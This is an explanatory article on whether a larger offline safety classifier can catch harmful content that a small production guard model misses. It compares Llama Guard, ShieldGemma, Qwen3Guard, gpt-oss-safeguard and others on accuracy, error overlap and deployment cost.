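# Small safety classifiers in production and larger ones offline: can the second catch what the first misses?

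## What the two classifiers do and why developers use both

A safety classifier, also called a guard model, checks whether text breaks a written content policy. Developers of chat assistants and other products built on large language models use safety classifiers to check what users type (the prompt) and what the product writes back (the response). They often use a small, fast production classifier for live traffic and a larger, slower offline classifier for stored conversations, training data or test sets. The production classifier can block an item before the user sees a result. Whether the offline classifier can find harmful content that the production classifier misses depends partly on how these models classify text and on what counts as an error.

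### From text to verdict

Most guard models are general language models that developers have fine-tuned, or trained further on labelled examples, until they reliably answer one question about a text. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) described the first of Meta's models of this kind. The model's input contains instructions, a list of forbidden categories with a description of each, the conversation to judge, and the format of the answer. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe", and follows "unsafe" with a code for the category that the text violates.

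The same model can judge a prompt alone or a response together with its prompt, and the two judgments can differ. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The prompt is safe, but the response isn't. Ollama's *llama-guard3*, a documentation page for software that runs models on a developer's own machine, shows the same example with a llama, for which the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 returns "unsafe" and "S2", the code for non-violent crimes. A product that checked only prompts would presumably pass both exchanges, even though its classifier had judged the prompts correctly.

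Behind the word there is a number. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and a developer can read those probabilities directly. According to Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* model card, the probability of the first token serves as the score for "unsafe". ShieldGemma, a family of guard models from Google, answers "Yes" or "No" to the question whether a text violates a policy. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ShieldGemma*, turn the probabilities of those two tokens into a score:

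score = (P(Yes)^(1/T) + α) / (P(Yes)^(1/T) + P(No)^(1/T) + 2α)

T and α control how extreme the scores are. With T = 1 and α = 0, the values used for the published results, the formula reduces to P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)). If the model assigns a probability of 0.30 to "Yes", 0.60 to "No" and the remaining 0.10 to other tokens, the score is 0.33. A positive α moves scores towards 0.5, so α = 0.1 would raise this one to 0.36. Zeng and colleagues score each type of harm separately and use the highest score as the overall one.

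Google's *ShieldGemma model card* calls this use "scoring mode". The model's instructions are to answer "Yes" or "No" and then explain step by step, but in scoring mode it never writes the explanation. It processes the text once, and the developer takes the probabilities it assigns to "Yes" and "No" as the next word, which is much quicker than generating the explanation.

The last step is to compare the score with a threshold. An item that scores 0.33 is classified as safe if the threshold is 0.5 and harmful if it is 0.3. Zeng and colleagues recommend that developers adjust the threshold to their own use, since the model may be too conservative as a filter on responses. But some software doesn't let developers set one. Mozilla.ai maintains a library of ready-made guard models, and the *Llama Guard* page in its documentation describes a wrapper that checks the output for the word "unsafe"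 and returns no score. That amounts to a fixed threshold, roughly where "unsafe" becomes more likely than "safe". The same library's *ShieldGemma* wrapper accepts both a policy and a threshold.

A score of 0.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of harm only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that its scores match the real frequency of harm. The formula doesn't guarantee this.

A newer kind of classifier reasons in writing before it gives a label. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announces the release of two such models, which take a policy and a text and reason about how the policy applies to the text. Developers can read this reasoning, but generating it makes the models slower.

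### Counting the errors

A classifier can be wrong in two ways. A miss, or false negative, is a harmful item that it calls safe. A false alarm, or false positive, is a harmless item that it calls harmful. Suppose a classifier judges 1,000 items, of which 100 are harmful:

| | Flagged as harmful | Called safe | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful items | 80 | 20 (misses) | 100 |
| Harmless items | 45 (false alarms) | 855 | 900 |
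| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 80 of 125, or 64%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. People often confuse this rate with the share of flags that are wrong, which is 36% in the table.

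F1 combines precision and recall in one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.71. It's convenient, but it's a poor guide to how many harmful items the classifier misses. If developers raise the threshold until the classifier flags only 60 of the harmful items and 9 of the harmless ones, precision rises to 87% and recall falls to 60%. F1 is still 0.71, although misses have doubled from 20 to 40.

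Each threshold gives one pair of values for precision and recall. Plotting precision against recall for all thresholds gives a curve, and the area under it (AUPRC) measures how well the scores rank harmful items above harmless ones. A perfect ranking gets 1, and random scores get about the share of harmful items in the test set, which is 0.10 in the example. Inan and colleagues recommend AUPRC as an aid to choosing a threshold, but it doesn't measure how many harmful items a product misses at the threshold it uses. Neither does the "optimal F1" that Zeng and colleagues report, which is F1 at the threshold most favourable to the model.

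Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of all traffic that is harmful. For English responses, Meta reports that Llama Guard 3-8B has a precision of 0.947, a recall of 0.931 and a false-positive rate of 0.040. These figures imply that a little over 40% of the test responses were harmful, a much higher share than in any ordinary chat product. If 1% of responses were harmful, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 19%, so roughly four in five flags would be false alarms.

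### A small model and a large one

A common example is using Llama Guard 3-1B in production and ShieldGemma 27B offline. Both models date from 2024, and they have 1 billion and 27 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training), respectively.

Meta built the small one to make moderation cheaper. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-1B* model card lists 13 categories of hazard, including violent crimes, defamation, privacy and elections. The categories follow a taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, but developers can drop categories from the input or write their own. The model supports eight languages. Meta also made a pruned version for phones by removing layers and other parts that contributed little. It advises developers to consider the 8-billion-parameter model where possible, since it may classify better, though it costs more to deploy.

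ShieldGemma comes in three sizes (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters), all fine-tuned from Google's Gemma 2 models. It works in English and targets four kinds of harm: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate speech and harassment. Each input includes the text of the policy, and Google warns that the model is highly sensitive to how that text is worded.

Zeng and colleagues say in their introduction that they released their classifier in three sizes because most moderation tools came in only one, which may not suit every deployment. Larger models could do better at tasks such as LLM-as-a-judge, in which a language model grades the output of other models, while smaller ones might be preferable for online filtering because they reduce latency (the delay before the user gets an answer) and computing cost. This reasoning supports choosing a model size for each task, but it doesn't establish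 whether a large model would catch much that a small one missed.

At 16 bits, each parameter takes up 2 bytes, so a model with 1 billion parameters needs about 2 gigabytes of memory and one with 27 billion needs about 54. These figures cover only the parameters; the text being examined takes up more. The smaller model fits on a laptop or a recent phone, while the larger one needs a data-centre processor with, say, 80 gigabytes, or several smaller processors. Storing parameters at lower precision reduces the memory needed for both. For example, the pruned Llama Guard has 1.123 billion parameters, which take up a little over half a gigabyte at 4 bits each. A model of this type with 27 times the parameters also does roughly 27 times the arithmetic for each token it reads.

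Size doesn't fully determine speed, though. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion of them for any one token, according to its model card, so it needs a lot of memory but comparatively little arithmetic per token. OpenAI still offers a version with 21 billion parameters for lower latency. Reasoning also requires extra computation. OpenAI acknowledges that reasoning classifiers are hard to run across all of a platform's content, and reports that in some launches safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing power. Internally, the company uses smaller classifiers to select what its reasoning classifier examines.

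Newer classifiers have come out since the 2024 pair. According to NVIDIA's description, Meta's Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and judges images as well as text. Google's second-generation *ShieldGemma model card* describes a 4-billion-parameter classifier for images, so it doesn't replace the 27-billion-parameter text model. Developers still have the same reasons to run a small classifier on live traffic and a larger one offline.

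### Four jobs for an offline classifier

"Offline" covers several kinds of work, and only one of them looks at what the production classifier let through.

Some developers use a model to choose which training examples people should label. When Zeng and colleagues built ShieldGemma, they had about 134,000 examples, most of them synthetic rather than sent by users, and could get human labels for only a fraction. An earlier model, Gemma 1, estimated the probability that each example broke a policy. The team favoured examples with a probability near 0.5, where the model was least sure, and spread the selection across clusters of similar texts. They also kept 10% of the examples on which the model was confident, in case it was wrong. Three human raters judged each of the resulting 15,000 examples.

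The offline classifier can also score a chat model before release. The developer sends the chat model a set of test prompts and uses the classifier to measure what share of the responses break the policy. Developers can also try out a policy before it takes effect. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* suggests running a draft policy over content to see how gpt-oss-safeguard would label it, which can expose definitions that are too broad. Developers could run the same test set through the production classifier to learn what sort of item it tends to miss, though users may write quite different prompts from those in the test set.

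Distillation means training a small classifier to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. Meta fine-tuned the pruned version of Llama Guard 3-1B this way, using Llama Guard 3-8B as the teacher. The small model learned to match the scores the large one gave to each possible token, as well as the correct labels. The standard 1B model did not go through this step. Distillation can reduce the number of misses a future production classifier makes, but it doesn't find those the current one has already made.

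In log review, the developer runs the offline classifier over stored conversations that the production classifier called safe. OpenAI names this kind of work as a use for its models. According to its user guide, the teenage safety policies published in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) are meant for both real-time filtering and offline analysis of user-generated content. A production miss is a harmful item in live traffic that the production classifier passed, so the developer can find one directly only in a record of that traffic. If a chat model and its classifier both run on a user's phone, which is what Meta pruned its model for, the developer may have no logs to review. If a product logs only prompts, the developer can't use log review to find harmful responses.

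### The argument in five premises

The case for using the larger classifier as a check on the smaller one is seldom set out in full. It concerns log review, and its conclusion is that running the offline classifier over what the production classifier passed will turn up harmful content that the developer can still do something about. To get there, an advocate needs all five of these premises:

1. **Greater accuracy.** The offline classifier judges the product's content more accurately than the production classifier does. The relevant content is whatever the product's own users write and receive, in their languages and on their subjects.

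2. **Different errors.** The offline classifier flags at least some of the harmful items that the production classifier misses. These are recoverable misses. Harmful items that both call safe are shared misses, and no comparison of the two verdicts will reveal them. Greater accuracy doesn't settle the matter, because a classifier can earn it just by raising fewer false alarms while missing exactly the same harmful items.

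3. **Same policy.** Both classifiers apply the same written rules. Otherwise an item that one passes and the other flags may be a case that the two policies treat differently, with neither classifier in error.

4. **Finds separable from false alarms.** The developer can tell the recoverable misses from the harmless items that the offline classifier flags by mistake, and can do so with the reviewers and the time available.

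5. **Usefulness of a late find.** Finding a miss after the user has already received the response still allows the developer to prevent or reduce some harm, whether in that case or in later ones.

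## How much more accurate larger classifiers are

Larger classifiers usually score higher than smaller ones from the same family, but often by only a few points of F1, and sometimes they score lower. Size predicts accuracy poorly across families, because differences in training can matter more than a tenfold difference in parameters. A particular larger classifier may well be more accurate than a particular smaller one on a given product's traffic, but a developer can't infer that from the parameter counts.

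### Google's and Meta's tests in 2024

Google tested all three sizes of its classifier on four datasets. Two were its own, one of prompts and one of responses, and *ShieldGemma* reports that together they contain 4,500 examples, about 41% of them harmful. The two external datasets were OpenAI Moderation, which contains 1,680 passages of web text, and ToxicChat, which contains about 10,000 prompts that people typed into a public chatbot. Each cell below gives the optimal F1 and then the AUPRC.

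| | Google's prompts | Google's responses | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.825 / 0.887 | 0.743 / 0.802 | 0.812 / 0.887 | 0.704 / 0.778 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.828 / 0.894 | 0.753 / 0.817 | 0.821 / 0.907 | 0.694 / 0.782 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.830 / 0.883 | 0.758 / 0.806 | 0.805 / 0.886 | 0.729 / 0.811 |

Zeng and colleagues call their 2B, 9B and 27B models comparable on Google's own test sets, where the 2B and 27B models have the same average AUPRC. On the external sets, they report an average AUPRC 1.7% higher for the 27B model than for the 2B, and 1.2% higher for the 9B than for the 2B. The 27B model's gain over the 2B comes entirely from ToxicChat, since it scores 0.001 lower on OpenAI Moderation. The 27B model isn't clearly better than the 9B either, as the 9B has the higher AUPRC on three of the four sets.

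Some of these differences could be noise. Google's prompt set has roughly 900 harmful items, so a measured recall of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. Zeng and colleagues describe the larger models' advantage on new harm types and text styles as slight, and say it needs further experiments.

Meta found a wider gap. Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, compared the 8B and 1B versions of Llama Guard 3 with a 440 MB pruned version for phones. They used an internal test based on the MLCommons hazard categories. Each cell gives F1 and then the false-positive rate.

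| | English | French | Hindi | Italian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 0.939 / 4.0% | 0.943 / 3.6% | 0.871 / 5.0% | 0.873 / 3.8% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.899 / 9.0% | 0.939 / 1.2% | 0.815 / 8.8% | 0.897 / 11.1% |
| Compressed version (440 MB) | 0.904 / 8.4% | 0.873 / 7.2% | 0.782 / 10.4% | 0.897 / 11.1% |

In English the 8B model is better on both measures, but it probably catches only slightly more of the harmful items. Judging by Meta's published figures, about 43% of the English test items were harmful. If the 1B model was tested on the same items, its F1 and false-positive rate imply a recall of about 91%, against 93% for the 8B. Out of 1,000 harmful items, the 1B model would miss about 88 and the 8B about 69. At the published threshold, about three quarters of the 8B model's F1 advantage comes from raising fewer false alarms. A developer could lower that threshold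 to catch more harmful items, but the model would then raise more false alarms.

The gap is wider in Hindi and almost disappears in French. In Italian, the 1B model has the higher F1 despite nearly three times the rate of false alarms. On the same test items, that is only possible if it caught more of the harmful ones. It may flag Italian text more readily, in which case the difference is more in threshold than in ability. The Italian result deserves some caution because the 1B and compressed models have identical Italian figures on both measures, which could be a copying error.

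The compressed version needs about a seventh of the storage of the standard 1B model but does slightly better in English, probably because Meta trained it to imitate the 8B model. Fedorov and colleagues say its F1 equals or beats the 1B model's in five of the eight other languages, but their table shows this for only four.

### Why the two companies' scores don't compare

The F1 scores in the two tables can't be compared directly, so they don't show that Llama Guard 3-1B, with 0.899, is far better than ShieldGemma 27B, with 0.758 on responses. Meta and Google used different test items and policies. Google reports F1 at each model's best threshold, whereas Meta gives one F1 and one false-positive rate for each model. Google also drew its test and training examples from the same pool of 15,000, so its models were tested on examples similar to those they were trained on.

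Even two tests by the same company can give the same model very different scores. Llama Guard 3-8B had an F1 of 94% in Meta's 2024 results, but about 53% on English responses in a later in-house test, where those responses were apparently much harder to judge. The 53% is derived from Meta's results for Llama Guard 4, which NVIDIA reproduces. Llama Guard 4 had a recall of 69%, a false-positive rate of 11% and an F1 of 61% on English responses, changes of +4, −3 and +8 points from Llama Guard 3-8B. The older model's recall was therefore about 65%.

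The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen language models, allows a fairer comparison because it tests both families on the same items. On average over seven sets of English prompts, Llama Guard 3-8B has an F1 of 79.4 and ShieldGemma 27B has 70.0 (from here on, F1 is on a scale of 0 to 100). On seven sets of responses, the averages are 70.7 and 65.9. The gap varies widely between sets, partly because the two models follow different policies. ShieldGemma 27B leads by 19 points on ToxicChat and trails by 42 on the prompts of HarmBench, a test set of harmful requests.

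The Qwen team didn't test Llama Guard 3-1B. But if it trails the 8B version on these sets by as little as it does on Meta's English test, it would match or beat ShieldGemma 27B on average. That's a guess, but it shows that a developer who pairs the two can't assume the offline classifier is better.

### Newer classifiers

Developers have since released several families of classifiers in more than one size, and three publications besides the Qwen team's allow comparisons within a family. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) covers the two sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) covers classifiers trained at three sizes to reason before giving a verdict, and *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers two sizes trained to do the same for text, images, video and audio. The test sets differ between sources, so the F1 scores below are comparable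 only within a row.

| Smaller and larger model | Text judged | Smaller | Larger | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ShieldGemma 9B and 27B | English prompts | 70.4 | 70.0 | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* |
| ShieldGemma 9B and 27B | English responses | 62.2 | 65.9 | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* |
| Llama Guard 3-8B and 4-12B | English prompts | 79.4 | 75.9 | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* |
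| Llama Guard 3-8B and 4-12B | English responses | 70.7 | 67.5 | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B and 8B | English prompts | 88.1 | 90.0 | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20b and 120b | ToxicChat prompts | 79.9 | 79.3 | OpenAI |
| GuardReasoner 1B and 8B | Prompts | 77.7 | 81.1 | Liu and colleagues |
| GuardReasoner 1B and 8B | Responses | 79.1 | 81.2 | Liu and colleagues |
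| GuardReasoner-Omni 3B and 7B | Text prompts | 83.8 | 82.0 | Zhu and colleagues |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 3B and 7B | Text responses | 75.3 | 75.0 | Zhu and colleagues |

Qwen3Guard is probably the cleanest comparison of sizes, because the Qwen team trained every size in the same way. The 8B model has about thirteen times the parameters of the 0.6B model and scores 1.9 points higher on average. These averages use whichever of two modes scored better on each test. Strict mode counts "controversial" content as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. On ToxicChat, a developer would lose more points by choosing the wrong mode than by choosing the small model. The 8B model scores 82.8 in loose mode and 68.9 in strict mode, while the 0.6B model scores 77.7 in loose mode.

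Size seems to help more outside English. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which presents another family of reasoning classifiers, also reports multilingual scores for Qwen3Guard. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard scores 79.3 on prompts at 0.6B, 84.1 at 4B and 85.7 at 8B. These scores seem to fit Meta's Hindi result, but on responses the 8B model scores slightly below the 4B.

Llama Guard 4 has 50% more parameters than Llama Guard 3-8B, but the two differ in more than size. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* model card, Meta started from Llama 4 Scout, which has one shared and sixteen specialised blocks of parameters ("experts") in each of some layers. Meta removed the specialised experts and, without further pretraining, fine-tuned what remained to classify both text and images. In Meta's in-house test, Llama Guard 4 matched or exceeded Llama Guard 3-8B overall. The Qwen team found it worse on English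 text, as did Zhu and colleagues, whose average scores on text prompts were 62.8 for Llama Guard 4 and 67.7 for Llama Guard 3-8B.

In OpenAI's main internal test of gpt-oss-safeguard, which is harder than most, the model receives several policies at once and scores a point only if it classifies the text correctly under all of them. The 20b model classified 43.6% of items correctly by this standard, and the 120b model 46.3%. Both have an F1 of 82.9 on the OpenAI Moderation set. The 120b model uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, which may help explain why a sixfold difference in total size has so little effect.

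*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, includes both of these classifiers. The company produced it in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the models tested, but says it conducted the analysis independently. It calls the comparison exploratory and not a full benchmark launch. Each model classified 7,232 prompts from three public datasets, including ToxicChat, in which only about 7% of the prompts are toxic. Artificial Analysis reports F1, recall and the share of harmless prompts that each model allows, so a developer can see which kind of error a model makes. But it tested no responses, and it left out Llama Guard 3-1B and ShieldGemma 27B. It tested ShieldGemma 9B with one broad rule that also covered fraud and cyber abuse, which are outside the four kinds of harm that Google advertises the model for.

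Labelling errors in the tests can change scores by more than the differences between model sizes. Liu and colleagues asked three annotators to relabel items that their model had got wrong according to the official labels, showing them the model's explanations. With the corrected labels, the 8B model's F1 on prompts rose from 81.1 to 89.9. The procedure favours the model, since the annotators read its arguments and reviewed only its apparent mistakes. Still, the result casts doubt on any ranking based on a difference of two or three points.

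The measured gap between model sizes also depends on how the models are run. Liu and colleagues report an F1 of 6.9 for ShieldGemma 2B on ToxicChat, while Google reports 70.4. Their figure for the 9B model, 67.9, is close to Google's 69.4, so something probably went wrong when they ran the 2B model. A reader who saw only their table would conclude that moving from 2B to 9B raises F1 by about 60 points.

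### Training, reasoning and size

An offline classifier often differs from a production classifier in several ways besides size. It may have been trained on better data, reason before answering, process longer conversations, or take its policy as part of the input. Small models can have any of these advantages too, so their effects are worth separating from the effect of size.

Liu and colleagues come closest to doing this for reasoning. They fine-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on a mix of four public datasets. Without reasoning, the models' average F1 scores across prompts, responses and refusal detection were 74.7, 72.7 and 67.5, so the largest model did worst overall, although it did best on responses. They then used GPT-4o to write reasoning steps for nearly the same examples and trained the models to produce such steps before a verdict. The averages rose to 81.0,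 81.9 and 83.3. The best 8B model without reasoning, which they trained on just one of the datasets, averaged 78.9, less than the 1B model with reasoning.

Reasoning adds time rather than memory use. On a single data-centre processor, it raised the 1B model's time per query from 8 to 27 milliseconds because the model wrote about 254 tokens instead of 19. The 8B model took 14 milliseconds without reasoning. A developer could reasonably conclude that a small model that reasons is a better offline classifier than a large one that doesn't.

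More training data can also make up for a model's smaller size. When Liu and colleagues trained on about 100,000 examples, the 1B model scored 76.1 on prompts and the 8B model 77.8. With about 128,000 examples from a wider mix of datasets, the 1B model scored 78.6, higher than the 8B model trained on the smaller set.

*CHILLGuard* (2026) describes a classifier for fine-grained categories of harm in Chinese text. The classifier and Qwen3Guard both use Qwen3 as their base model. On CHILLGuard's own test set, the 4-billion-parameter CHILLGuard has an F1 of 89.4, and Qwen3Guard's strict mode at the same size has 76.3. Part of the gap must come from the test set, which uses the categories CHILLGuard learned. But a small classifier trained on the categories in a product's own policy would have the same advantage.

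Large general models that haven't been trained as safety classifiers can do surprisingly badly. On Meta's internal test, GPT-4 had an English F1 of 0.805 and a false-positive rate of 15.2%, both worse than the 440 MB classifier's. OpenAI's figures allow a cleaner comparison, because it made the larger safeguard model from the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss model. The original model classified 32.5% of items correctly under all policies. Safety training raised that to 46.3%, a gain of about 14 points, whereas moving from the 20b safeguard model to the 120b added less than 3 points.

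If a model reads its policy at run time, a developer can change the rules without retraining it. Both gpt-oss-safeguard models work this way, so this advantage doesn't depend on size. It also doesn't guarantee greater accuracy. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard when it reasons directly from a policy, and suggests that developers may prefer a dedicated classifier for more complex risks. This casts doubt on the first premise, because a company that has already labelled that much of its own traffic may have a small production classifier that is more accurate than the large reasoning model it uses for review.

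Larger classifiers don't always accept longer inputs either. Google trained all three sizes of ShieldGemma on inputs of at most about 8,000 tokens, while Llama Guard 3-8B has a context window (the most text it can take in at once) of 128,000. A long conversation might therefore fit into Llama Guard 3-8B but not into the larger ShieldGemma models. It's hard to tell from these benchmarks how much the extra context improves accuracy, because they consist mostly of single prompts or short exchanges. Artificial Analysis lists tests on multi-turn conversations as something guardrail benchmarks still need.

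### Specialist and unfamiliar content

Most public benchmarks contain fairly plain requests for obviously harmful things. But products in finance, medicine or law receive requests whose harm only someone who knows the field can see. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to hide high "haircuts" when valuing assets. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the user is asking for help with misleading accounts.

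Choi and colleagues built a test of 2,275 such items, both harmful and harmless, and ran existing classifiers on it. The table compares the F1 on these items with the average on public benchmarks. They also trained their own 7B classifier, ExpGuard, partly on specialist examples.

| | Public benchmarks, prompts | Specialist prompts | Public benchmarks, responses | Specialist responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
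| ShieldGemma 9B | 68.4 | 17.3 | 58.0 | 9.3 |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 78.9 | 71.1 | 66.8 | 84.2 |
| WildGuard 7B | 84.2 | 84.4 | 78.8 | 77.4 |
| ExpGuard 7B | 85.7 | 93.3 | 78.5 | 92.7 |

Scores on the public sets poorly predict scores on the specialist ones. ShieldGemma 9B scores about 50 points lower on the specialist sets, and its F1 on financial prompts is 2.4. Llama Guard 3-8B scores 12 points lower than WildGuard, a classifier from the Allen Institute for AI, on public responses but 7 points higher on specialist ones. ExpGuard and WildGuard are almost equal on the public sets, but ExpGuard is 9 points ahead on specialist prompts and 15 on specialist responses. All four models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so size explains almost none of these differences.

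Specialist training data explains some of the difference. When Choi and colleagues retrained ExpGuard without the specialist examples, its F1 fell from 93.3 to 85.3 on specialist prompts but by less than a point on specialist responses.

GPT-4o wrote the test's harmful prompts from technical terms and Wikipedia summaries, so real users may write differently. Three language models assigned the labels, and people with relevant professional experience checked only the financial part, where they agreed closely with the models. Some labels are debatable. For example, a question about arbitrage betting is labelled harmful, though Choi and colleagues admit that the practice isn't always illegal. ShieldGemma probably got such poor results largely because its policy has no category for fraud or unqualified advice, but a bank using it to review logs would have the same problem whatever the cause.

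Choi and colleagues didn't test any family at two sizes, so their results don't show whether a larger model would handle jargon better. The Qwen team's comparison offers indirect evidence that it might. One of its test sets consists of reasoning traces and responses from reasoning models, a kind of text that was rare when Google built ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma's 9B model scores 61.1 on this set and its 27B model scores 68.0, a much wider gap than on most of the other sets. But Llama Guard's newer 12B model scores lower than its 8B model, at 59.3 against 72.0.

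Larger models also tend to know more facts, and judging some harms requires that knowledge. Fedorov and colleagues say a classifier may need current facts to judge content involving defamation, intellectual property and elections, and they recommend more complex systems for products where those categories matter. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b answers 14.2% correctly and the 20b model 7.2%. Despite this gap, the two models perform almost equally on ToxicChat, perhaps because judging its prompts rarely takes specialist knowledge. The larger model's knowledge could help more on legal or medical traffic, but OpenAI didn't test either model on that kind of content.

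## Which misses a second classifier can find

An offline classifier finds more of the production classifier's misses when the two classifiers' errors overlap less, and overall accuracy doesn't measure that overlap. In most published measurements, language models fail on the same items far more often than they would by chance. Choosing a second model from a different developer reduces the overlap less reliably than one might expect.

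### Recall and overlap

Suppose a product receives 1,000 harmful items, and both classifiers judge all of them:

| | Offline classifier flags | Offline classifier passes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Production classifier flags | 730 | 70 | 800 |
| Production classifier passes | 120 (recoverable misses) | 80 (shared misses) | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The production classifier has a recall of 80% and the offline classifier 85%. The offline classifier finds 120 of the production classifier's 200 misses, or 60%. If the two classifiers' errors were independent, it would find 85% of those misses, leaving 30 shared misses instead of 80.

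Given the two recall figures, log review could recover anywhere from 50 to all 200 of the items that the production classifier misses. It recovers 50 if all 150 items that the offline classifier misses are among those 200, and 200 if the classifiers share no misses. A less accurate offline classifier can be more useful. One with a recall of 70% and errors independent of the production classifier's would find 140 of the 200, which is 20 more than the classifier in the table.

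Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula that connects these numbers. If two safeguards judge the same inputs and let harmful ones through at rates m₁ and m₂, then

share that both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With miss rates of 0.20 and 0.15, the 80 shared misses correspond to a correlation of 0.35. Keeping the same two miss rates and changing only the correlation gives:

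| Correlation between misses | Shared misses | Recoverable misses, out of 200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30 | 170 |
| 0.07 | 40 | 160 |
| 0.29 | 71 | 129 |
| 0.35 | 80 | 120 |
| 0.60 | 116 | 84 |
| 0.84 (the maximum for these rates) | 150 | 50 |

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a positive correlation reduces the benefit of a second safeguard but does not eliminate it. Even at 0.60, the offline classifier in this example would find two in five of the production classifier's misses.

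### Two sizes of Llama Guard

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRoute*, wanted to train a small model to choose between the verdicts of Llama Guard 3-1B and 3-8B on each item. They first calculated the best result such a model could achieve, using a hypothetical "oracle" that knows every item's correct label. The oracle uses the 8B model's verdict only where the 8B model is right and the 1B model is wrong, and keeps the 1B model's verdict everywhere else. The test items were 1,689 pairs of prompts and responses from WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard, and 282 of them were harmful.

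| | F1 | Items on which it uses the 8B model's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.670 | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 0.705 | 100% |
| Hypothetical chooser | 0.810 | 5.09% |

The chooser beats the 8B model while hardly using it because the 8B model is wrong on some items that the 1B model gets right. The F1 scores imply that there were at least 38 such items. Switching entirely to the 8B model corrects some of the 1B model's errors but adds new ones, whereas the chooser is wrong only where both models are. *Signed Rescue Routing* (2026), which studies when to pass a question from a small language model to a large one, attributes cases where only the smaller model is right to sensitivity to the prompt, specialisation in certain subjects and differences in how models format their answers.

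The 5.09% comes to about 86 items, which include both misses that the 8B model catches and false alarms that it avoids, so it isn't a rate of recoverable misses. The example Lee and colleagues print is a false alarm. A user asks how to dispose of a body in the video game *Hitman*, and the chatbot explains. The 1B model flags the exchange, while the 8B model correctly passes it. Log review would never find this item, because the production classifier has already flagged it.

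Lee and colleagues don't split the 86 items into misses and false alarms in this result, but correcting 86 verdicts can raise F1 from 0.670 to 0.810 only if between 13 and 60 of them were misses. If 13 were, the 8B model would have found about an eighth of the 1B model's misses, and if 60 were, it would have found all of them. The result therefore shows that the two models' errors differ, but it provides very little information about how many misses the larger one would recover.

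The chooser's decisions on HarmBench give some idea of where the two sizes differ. It turned to the 8B model most often for requests that use persuasion techniques to get a harmful answer, and less often for a well-known attack that adds machine-generated text to a request. Lee and colleagues suggest that the 1B model's training data already contained many examples of that attack. If so, a larger model from the same family may help most with kinds of content the small one saw less of in training.

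### Why classifiers miss the same items

One reason is a shared base model. According to *Granite Guardian* (2024), IBM's paper on its own classifiers, Llama Guard 3-8B comes from Llama 3.1 and the 1B version from Llama 3.2, while every size of ShieldGemma comes from Gemma 2. Fine-tuning trains a model to apply a policy, but much of its information about language and the world comes from earlier training. If a slang term or dialect was rare in the training data of a family's base models, the small and large classifiers may both misclassify text that uses it.

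Classifiers with different names can share an origin. Choi and colleagues list the models behind several classifiers, and both versions of Aegis-Guard were made by further fine-tuning the original Llama Guard. WildGuard is based on Mistral-7B, so it's less closely related to Llama Guard than Aegis-Guard is.

Classifiers with different base models may still have learned from the same labelled examples. Safety datasets are expensive to produce, so developers reuse public ones. If a dataset's annotators missed a type of harm, or if it contains only plainly worded examples, every classifier trained on it can miss the same cases.

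Distillation is a more direct cause of shared misses, because the small classifier learns the larger one's mistakes too. A harmful item that the teacher confidently passes becomes an example of safe text for the student. Distillation may still reduce the student's total misses, but the teacher, if used as the offline classifier, may also miss a larger share of those that remain.

Sometimes neither classifier has the information it needs. A request for a named person's daily routine looks harmless unless the classifier also sees an earlier message in which the user threatens that person. If the developer gives both classifiers only the latest message, even one with 27 billion parameters can't detect the threat. The developer could catch some of these misses by rerunning even the small classifier on the whole conversation, if the logs contain it.

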